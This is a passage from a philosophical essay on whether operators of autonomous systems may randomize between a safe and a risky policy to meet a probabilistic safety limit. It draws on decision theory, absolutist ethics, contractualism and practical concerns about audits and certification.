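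The sure-thing principle, another axiom in the same list, counts against using the coin. According to this principle, if one ought to choose an option supposing that some event happens, and also supposing that it doesn't, one ought to choose it. If the coin lands on A, following the coin and taking A are the same. If it lands on B, under the limit the driver should take A. So taking A is never worse than following the coin and sometimes better, and on a version of the principle that allows ties, the driver should ignore the coin and take A.

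Someone who prefers the coin has to apply the limit to the plan as a whole and give up this principle. That is a respectable position, and according to the entry, theories with a general aversion to risk typically violate the principle too. But expected utility theory then can't justify preferring the coin, because for any penalty on failure, either A or B does at least as well as the coin.

The argument still succeeds against anyone who objects only to the coin's failure rate, because the icy road has the same one.

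### Spending a risk budget over many runs

Ono and colleagues imagined a fleet of 1,000 landers to make their lottery over landing sites sound less strange. Their defence amounts to this:

1. The operator will make many runs, and the limit applies to the total harm.
2. The total depends on how often each policy runs, and it doesn't matter which runs those are.
3. The operator should spend the permitted harm where it brings the most reward.
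4. Therefore the operator should run the dangerous policy as often as the budget allows.

This conclusion doesn't involve a coin toss, and the fleet plan doesn't need one. If a separate coin toss decided each lander's site, the number going to the second site would have a standard deviation of about 11, and this variation would benefit nobody.

When the benefit of the dangerous policy varies between runs, choosing when to use it is better than flipping a coin. Suppose half of the driver's trips are urgent, and taking B saves 15 on an urgent trip and 5 on any other. A fair coin saves 5 per trip on average. Taking B only on urgent trips saves 7.5 on average, with the same 1% failure rate. The coin is the best method only if the operator can't tell the runs apart or has a reason to ignore the differences. Choosing by urgency also lets the operator explain to a passenger why the trip took route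 B.

The claim that it doesn't matter which runs are dangerous fails for a fishery that can't recover between runs if it collapses. The claim is also doubtful when different people bear the risk in different runs, because one person's safe trip doesn't help another who crashes. And if the operator has promised each passenger a 99% chance of arriving, the limit may not apply to the total.

### Lotteries that share out a risk

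A lottery is sometimes attractive because it is fair. Suppose a hospital robot must carry a hazardous load past one of two wards. Each route exposes patients in the ward it passes to a 1% risk and leaves the other ward safe.

1. If two groups have equal claims to avoid a risk, and one of them must bear it, each should have an equal chance of avoiding it.
2. Always passing the same ward gives its patients no chance of avoiding it.
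3. A fair coin gives both wards an equal chance.
4. Therefore the coin is better than a fixed route.

An impartial expected-utility maximizer need not agree that equal chances matter. If an accident in one ward is as bad as an accident in the other, tossing a coin to choose the robot's route doesn't change how bad the result is on average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theorem by John Harsanyi that derives a form of utilitarianism from expected utility theory, impartiality and the ex ante Pareto principle, which says, roughly, that one option should be preferred to another if it gives each person better prospects. Anyone who thinks the coin is better than a fixed route has to reject one of these assumptions or count the fairness of the draw as part of the outcome. The entry cites a 1967 work by Diamond as one of several that use such ideas to clarify how egalitarians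 differ from their rivals.

Even if fairness matters, it supports few of the mixtures that CMDPs produce, because few of them share a burden among people with equal claims. The driver's coin flip determines which of two levels of risk the same passenger faces. A drone that flies straight through a closed airspace on 1% of its flights endangers the people below it on those flights, and no other group bears that risk in their place on the remaining flights.

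The hospital case is different if each ward has its own limit of 0.5%. Each fixed route then breaks one ward's limit, while choosing between them with a fair coin meets both limits. The robot has no cautious policy, so an operator who rejects the coin can't make the delivery. This is the best case for randomizing among policies that each break a limit. But if the robot passes the same patients every day, it can alternate between the wards, which is just as fair and easier to check.

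### After the coin has landed

The most direct objection concerns the moment when the operator learns that the coin has picked route B.

1. The limit forbids the operator to take a route with a failure probability above 1%.
2. The operator now knows that B has a failure probability of 1.5%.
3. The operator can still take A.
4. Therefore an operator who proceeds knowingly does what the limit forbids.

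A defender will say that the limit applies to the plan, which the operator adopted when the probability was 1%. One objection to this defence is that what people ought to do usually changes with their evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Frank Jackson's example of a doctor, Jill, whose patient has a minor skin complaint. Drug A will partly relieve it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure the patient and the other will kill him, and Jill can't tell which is which. She ought to prescribe A, although she knows that one of the other two would be better. If a laboratory then told her which drug was the cure, she ought to prescribe that one instead, even though she had already planned to prescribe A.

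A plan can bind someone despite new evidence when other people rely on it. An insurer, for example, has to pay after a fire even though it would do better by backing out. But the driver seems unlikely to owe anyone a trip on route B. A customer waiting for a delivery might have a claim to speed, but hardly to a route that the safety limit forbids.

The operator might avoid knowing the result by keeping it hidden. Whether this helps depends on which kind of probability matters morally. *Ex ante* approaches judge an action by each person's prospects before the outcome is known. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* defends a version that reduces a person's complaint according to the objective risk and disregards risk that exists only because someone lacks information. Once a coin has landed, the result is settled, so on this view hiding it shouldn't weaken the complaint of someone on route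 B. One can also judge an action by the evidence available to the agent, including a result left in an unopened envelope in the control room.

The operator can no longer switch to A if the software draws a route and launches the vehicle at once. No one then knowingly sends the vehicle along B, so responsibility shifts back to whoever removed the opportunity to reconsider. That person knew the software would sometimes choose B, though not on which trips.

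### Forbidden acts at low probability

Some people regard certain acts as forbidden whatever good they would do. Philosophers call them absolutists. An absolutist about the closed airspace could argue as follows:

1. The operator must never send the drone into the closed airspace, however much time this saves.
2. A forbidden act doesn't become permissible when the agent makes it improbable.
3. The lottery sends the drone into the airspace on 1% of its flights.
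4. Therefore the lottery is impermissible.

The claim about improbable acts runs into difficulty when absolutists extend it to every kind of uncertainty. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three ways to treat an act that might be of a forbidden kind. If any positive probability is enough to forbid it, almost every act is wrong, since almost any act might break a forgotten promise. An almost-sure constraint has the same defect when it forbids every road past a cliff. If the prohibition applies only at a probability of 100%, it will almost never apply. The third option is to forbid the act when the probability exceeds a threshold, as a chance constraint does.

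Thresholds also have a problem, which Tarsney credits to Smith and Jackson's *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save each group is to shoot the skier endangering it, who may be a murderer or may be unaware of the danger. Suppose shooting a skier is permissible if the probability that the skier is innocent is below 10%, and for each skier it is 9%. Then it is permissible to shoot either of them. But the probability that at least one is innocent is about 17%, so it seems impermissible to shoot both.

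The same thing happens with repeated lotteries. If an operator accepts up to a 5% chance of a forbidden flight, and each flight has a 1% chance of being forbidden, the chance of at least one forbidden flight is 4.9% over five flights and 5.9% over six. A series of six therefore exceeds the limit even though each flight is within it.

Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, replies that the threshold applies to each choice separately, and that a series of choices has no probability of its own to compare with the threshold. He counts choices by what the agent can control independently. An operator who can cancel any single flight makes six choices, each within the threshold. If the software offers only one setting for all six flights, the operator makes a single choice, which exceeds the threshold. Tarsney admits that such results are counterintuitive. In the skiers' case, on his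 view, one may kill both with a single bullet only if one could also have shot them separately.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch answer in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* that moral constraints protect individual people, not sums of people. On that view, six flights over six villages need no combined limit, because no villager faces more than one of them. The risks from six flights over the same village would still add up for the people who live there.

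Whether a risk falls below a threshold also depends on how one divides up the possibilities, which Barrington (2022) discusses in *Deontological decision theory*. An operator who may ignore any forbidden flight path with a probability below 1% could spread 5% of flights evenly over ten forbidden paths, at 0.5% each, and ignore them all.

None of these replies fully justifies the lottery, because it differs from the skiers' case in what the person acting knows. The person with the rifle doesn't know whether a skier is innocent, even when pulling the trigger, whereas the drone's operator knows as soon as the coin lands that the flight will enter the airspace. Suppose one court convicts only when it is 99% sure of guilt, so up to one in a hundred of the people it punishes is innocent. Another court never makes mistakes, but as a deterrent it also punishes one innocent person, chosen by lot,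 for every 99 guilty ones. Both may punish innocent people equally often, but hardly anyone would think that the low probability excuses the second court.

Tarsney's own justification for thresholds, which uses stochastic dominance, helps explain why. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. For example, a ticket that pays $2 if a fair coin lands tails dominates one that pays $1 if it lands heads.

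Tarsney applies this to someone who may have promised to help a friend paint her house, but would rather watch a game. Keeping a promise ranks above everything else, and breaking one ranks below. If there was no promise, the game is better than painting. Painting dominates the game exactly when the probability of a promise is at least one half. Tarsney concedes that this threshold seems much too lenient for serious prohibitions, such as the one against punishing the innocent, and treats it as a minimum requirement.

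The same test is far stricter when applied to the drone. When the lottery selects a permitted flight, the drone takes the same detour as under the cautious policy and saves no time. It saves time only on the forbidden flights, which rank below all other outcomes. Always taking the detour therefore dominates the lottery, even if only one flight in a billion is forbidden.

In the driver's case, route A doesn't dominate the coin. Route A avoids failure more often (99.5% against 99%), which favors it if failure ranks below every other outcome. But the coin gets the driver to the goal safely at a travel cost of 10 about 49% of the time, which route A never does. Absolutists therefore have a strong argument against a lottery that includes a deliberate violation, but a much weaker one against a lottery that includes a permissible kind of act with too high a chance of going wrong.

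A prohibition on intentional acts would make a similar distinction. It would cover a drone that flies straight through the airspace, but not one that flies along the edge and drifts in with the wind. Huemer doubts that such a rule solves the problem of risk in general, partly because people may be unsure of their own intentions. This uncertainty hardly arises for a drone with a written flight plan.

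### What the exposed person can say

The objections so far concern what the operator does, while contractualism starts from the people affected. This view, which T. M. Scanlon developed most prominently, holds that an action is right if and only if one can justify it to each person. It doesn't let many small benefits to different people outweigh one person's serious complaint.

1. The operator must be able to justify the lottery to each person it affects.
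2. Someone whom the draw exposes to danger can have a stronger complaint than anyone who would lose out if the operator were always cautious.
3. Pointing out that everyone's risk was acceptable before the draw doesn't answer this complaint.
4. Therefore the lottery is wrong.

In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) rejects the claim about prior risk. According to *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018), Frick holds that each person's complaint against an action should depend on how the action could be expected, before it is taken, to affect that person. Frick's main example involves a million children who will die of a virus without a vaccine.

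| Vaccine | Effect |
|---|---|
| 1 | Every child survives, but with one paralysed leg |
| 2 | Each child has a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying |
| 3 | 999,000 children survive unharmed and 1,000 known children die |

About 1,000 children are likely to die with either vaccine 2 or vaccine 3. Frick prefers vaccine 2 to vaccine 1, and vaccine 1 to vaccine 3. His argument begins with one child, Ann. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, vaccine 2 has an expected value of 9.99 for her, compared with 8 for vaccine 1. Someone who cared only about Ann would choose vaccine 2. The same is true for each of the other children, so someone who chooses vaccine 2 can tell every child, including those who die, that it was the best choice for them at the time.

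Under the rival *ex post* approach, we compare the complaints people will have once the outcome is known. We should then choose vaccine 1, because with vaccine 2 some child will almost certainly die. Rüger finds Frick's argument seductive but rejects it. He changes vaccine 3 so that 1,000 particular children are still certain to die, but a computer failure has erased the record of who they are. Each child's prospects are now as good as with vaccine 2, so Frick has to permit it. To Rüger, losing the record can't make the vaccine permissible, since the same children die.

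His other example has 26 hostages in glass boxes. A villain will either kill the one in the weakest box or permanently disfigure the other 25, which would reduce the value of their lives from 10 to 9.5. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the weakest box, contractualists agree that one must save her. If the boxes are opaque, the expected value of each hostage's life is about 9.62 if the villain kills one of them and 9.52 if he disfigures 25, so Frick's view implies that one should let him kill Zeta. Rüger can't see why making the boxes opaque should matter, and recommends an improved *ex post* approach.

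A lottery between policies raises the same question, but Frick's argument would support only lotteries in which the risk is in each person's own interest. A developer who sends 1% of users a harmful version to increase its revenue can't claim that the risk is in those users' interest. Neither can a company whose drones endanger people who never order anything. The argument applies much better to a driver who both bears the risk and saves the time.

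The justification also depends on when the operator had to choose. If the draw selects the dangerous policy and the operator can still change it, the operator has to choose again, and by then the exposed person's prospects are worse. Frick's own test, applied at that point, may favour the cautious policy. It supports going ahead only if the dangerous policy is still in that person's interest, or if the operator can no longer switch.

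The risk people faced beforehand also doesn't determine what the operator owes them if they are harmed. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the *ex ante* view can't explain why people harmed by useful but risky practices should be compensated. An operator who relies on the fairness of the draw would need some other reason to compensate them.

The *ex post* view has difficulties too. Zameska discusses the demand that it satisfy a principle called Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss. Under a principle of this kind, if two policies will harm equally many people, the operator gets no credit for leaving open who will be harmed. The exposed person's complaint would then count just as much against a deterministic policy that harms people at random at the same rate, so it would no longer be a complaint about drawing the policy at random.

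### A run that nobody can repeat

Cautious runs offset dangerous ones only if they take place. Someone planning a single mission might therefore argue:

1. A limit on average harm restricts what happens over a long series of runs.
2. A single irreversible run isn't part of such a series.
3. Therefore a limit on average harm gives no reason to permit a dangerous policy in that run.

The conclusion is too strong, because averages can guide a single choice. Suppose Jill must choose a drug for one patient, once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy assigns a utility of 100 to a complete cure, 90 to partial relief and −100 to death. Drug A, which gives partial relief, then has an expected utility of 90, while drugs B and C, which could each cure or kill the patient, have an expected utility of 0. This is a good reason for Jill to prescribe A, even though she will never see the average.

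But the numbers in Jill's case already reflect how bad each outcome is, and a count of damage may not. The entry notes that an outcome with twice the welfare need not have twice the utility. Likewise, 100 units of damage in one run can be much worse than one unit in each of 100 runs, for instance if a system can recover from small damage but not from large. The operator can take account of this and still use an average. On the chain, squaring the damage of each run before averaging gives these results:

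| Policy | Average damage | Average squared damage |
|---|---|---|
| Counting policy (5 lefts in every run) | 5 | 25 |
| Coin policy (a toss at every step) | 5 | 55 |
| Lottery policy (100 lefts in 5% of runs) | 5 | 500 |

With a budget of 25 for the squared damage, the counting policy is the only optimal one. So the objection to the long runs on the chain is mostly about how the operator measures harm. Squaring makes no difference if the only harm is a failure that counts as 1, since the square of 1 is 1. In that case, an operator who finds the risk of a single run too high needs a smaller budget.

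A single run also cannot always be assessed in isolation. If 200 companies each make one irreversible run with a 1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 87%, so a regulator has good reason to look at the total even though each company acts once. If the first failure would end everyone's activity, however, the average number of failures per run is no longer a useful guide, because there may be no later runs to average over.

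### Audits, liability and debugging

Practical reasons can also favour a deterministic policy, whatever one thinks of the moral arguments.

1. In safety-critical work, people must be able to predict, certify and reproduce what a system does, and someone must be accountable for it.
2. Random decisions make all of this harder.
3. The reward that an operator gains by randomizing is often not worth these difficulties.
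4. Therefore the operator should often use a deterministic policy, even if a mixture has a better average.

Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke (2024) give several examples of problems with randomized policies in *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty*. Patients and doctors may refuse to let chance decide between treatments, and the lack of legal frameworks for such decisions creates liability problems. A self-driving car that behaves differently in identical situations is hard for pedestrians and other drivers to predict, and certification may require reproducible behaviour. In a factory, random behaviour can hinder debugging and endanger workers who have to intervene manually. Some decisions also can't be random because they are physical, such as the layout of a facility in a supply chain.

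A mixed policy avoids some of these problems, because an investigator with a record of the single draw can reproduce that run as well as any other. A single trip on B doesn't show whether the operator followed the coin, but if the operator commits to the random numbers in advance, an outsider can check that no one changed the result. But a record doesn't help a pedestrian who has to guess what the car will do next. An inspector who certifies the two policies separately against the 1% limit will also reject B.

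The amount of reward lost by banning random choices varies greatly. Wu and colleagues study problems in which a limited number of estimates may be wrong and the operator wants the highest average reward in the worst case. In their small example, a policy that takes either of two actions with equal probability guarantees an average reward of one half, while no deterministic policy guarantees more than 0. Randomizing helps because the wrong estimate can affect only one of the two actions. In this model, the advantage of randomizing can be arbitrarily large. When only rewards are uncertain, the best randomized policy can also be computed efficiently, whereas finding the best deterministic one is NP-hard even with two time periods and one wrong estimate.

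Wu and colleagues acknowledge that random policies can do better on average but still expect some designers to avoid them. Avoiding them is reasonable for the Mars lander, where randomizing shortens the drive by only about 0.1%. It is less clearly reasonable when it means giving up half of the reward.

### A deterministic route with the same numbers

Suppose route C has a travel cost of 15 and fails 1% of the time, the same averages as choosing between A and B with a fair coin. If only the averages matter, the driver has no reason to prefer route C or the coin. Whether the driver has another reason to prefer one depends on when they learn about the danger.

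In one version, the danger on C is a fault in the road surface that gives no warning. Every trip has a 1% risk until it succeeds or fails. In the other version, C crosses a bridge that is icy half the time. The risk is 1.5% with ice and 0.5% without, and the driver can see the ice in time to turn back to route A.

| Objection | Coin between A and B | C with a hidden fault | C with visible ice |
|---|---|---|---|
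| The driver knowingly takes a risk above the limit | applies | doesn't apply | applies |
| The choice of route is hard to reproduce | applies without a record | doesn't apply | doesn't apply |
| A failure rate of 1% is too high | applies | applies | applies |
| The average ignores how bad a failure is | applies | applies | applies |

Only the objection about reproducing the choice is purely an objection to randomizing, and recording the draw largely answers it. The objection about knowledge concerns an operator who learns that the risk is above the limit and could still avoid it. The ice raises this objection even without a coin, as a bad sensor reading did for the rover in the cave. Replacing the coin with route C would not fix a failure rate that is too high, which calls for a smaller budget, or an average that ignores severity, which calls for a different measure of harm.

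The operator therefore has a reason to prefer C if its danger is hidden, because no one ever has to decide whether to make a trip that breaks the limit, and the operator can truthfully promise each passenger a 99% chance of arriving. The operator might even accept a higher cost for this. If C cost 16, the extra unit per trip would secure a limit that holds for every passenger. If the ice is visible, C's only advantage would be a simpler record for the driver.

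### Looking at the coin and drawing again

Suppose the operator sees the result of the fair coin toss before launch and may toss again. A cautious operator tosses again whenever the result is B, and a hasty one whenever it is A.

| Extra tosses allowed | Cautious: share of B | Travel cost | Failure | Hasty: share of B | Travel cost | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 15 | 1% | 50% | 15 | 1% |
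| 1 | 25% | 17.5 | 0.75% | 75% | 12.5 | 1.25% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 18.75 | 0.625% | 87.5% | 11.25 | 1.375% |
| No limit | 0% | 20 | 0.5% | 100% | 10 | 1.5% |

The hasty operator breaks the limit after one extra toss, even though every toss is fair. The stated failure rate of 1% therefore depends on someone enforcing a rule against drawing again. The cautious operator stays within the limit but loses more of the saving with each extra toss, and with unlimited tosses ends up with the best deterministic policy. A planner who expected one cautious extra toss could compensate by using a coin that picks B about 71% of the time, so that B comes up twice in a row half the time, but the operator would then want a third toss for the same reason.

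Whether the operator has a good reason to toss the coin again depends on what the limit is for. If the 1% limit stands for the penalty for failure at which A and B are equally good, the operator has no reason to prefer another result. An operator who is uneasy about proceeding with B is treating the limit as a standard that each trip must meet, and the original toss already violated that standard by allowing B to be selected.

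The case for keeping the first result is much stronger when the coin toss determines who bears the risk. Rüger considers two vaccines that would each fail a different group of 1,000 children, where nobody knows which children are in either group. One should choose between the vaccines at random. If one then learns the names of the children whom the chosen vaccine will fail, Rüger thinks one shouldn't switch, because switching would be an unnecessary second lottery that arbitrarily favours those children over the others.

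The hospital robot is in the same position. If the coin toss sends it past the first ward, another toss could help those patients only by shifting the risk to patients in the second ward, who have an equally strong claim to avoid it. A manager with a relative in the first ward could keep tossing until the robot went the other way. The patients in both wards therefore have a reason to want the first toss to be final. A passenger on route B has no such reason, because taking A instead would put no one else at risk.
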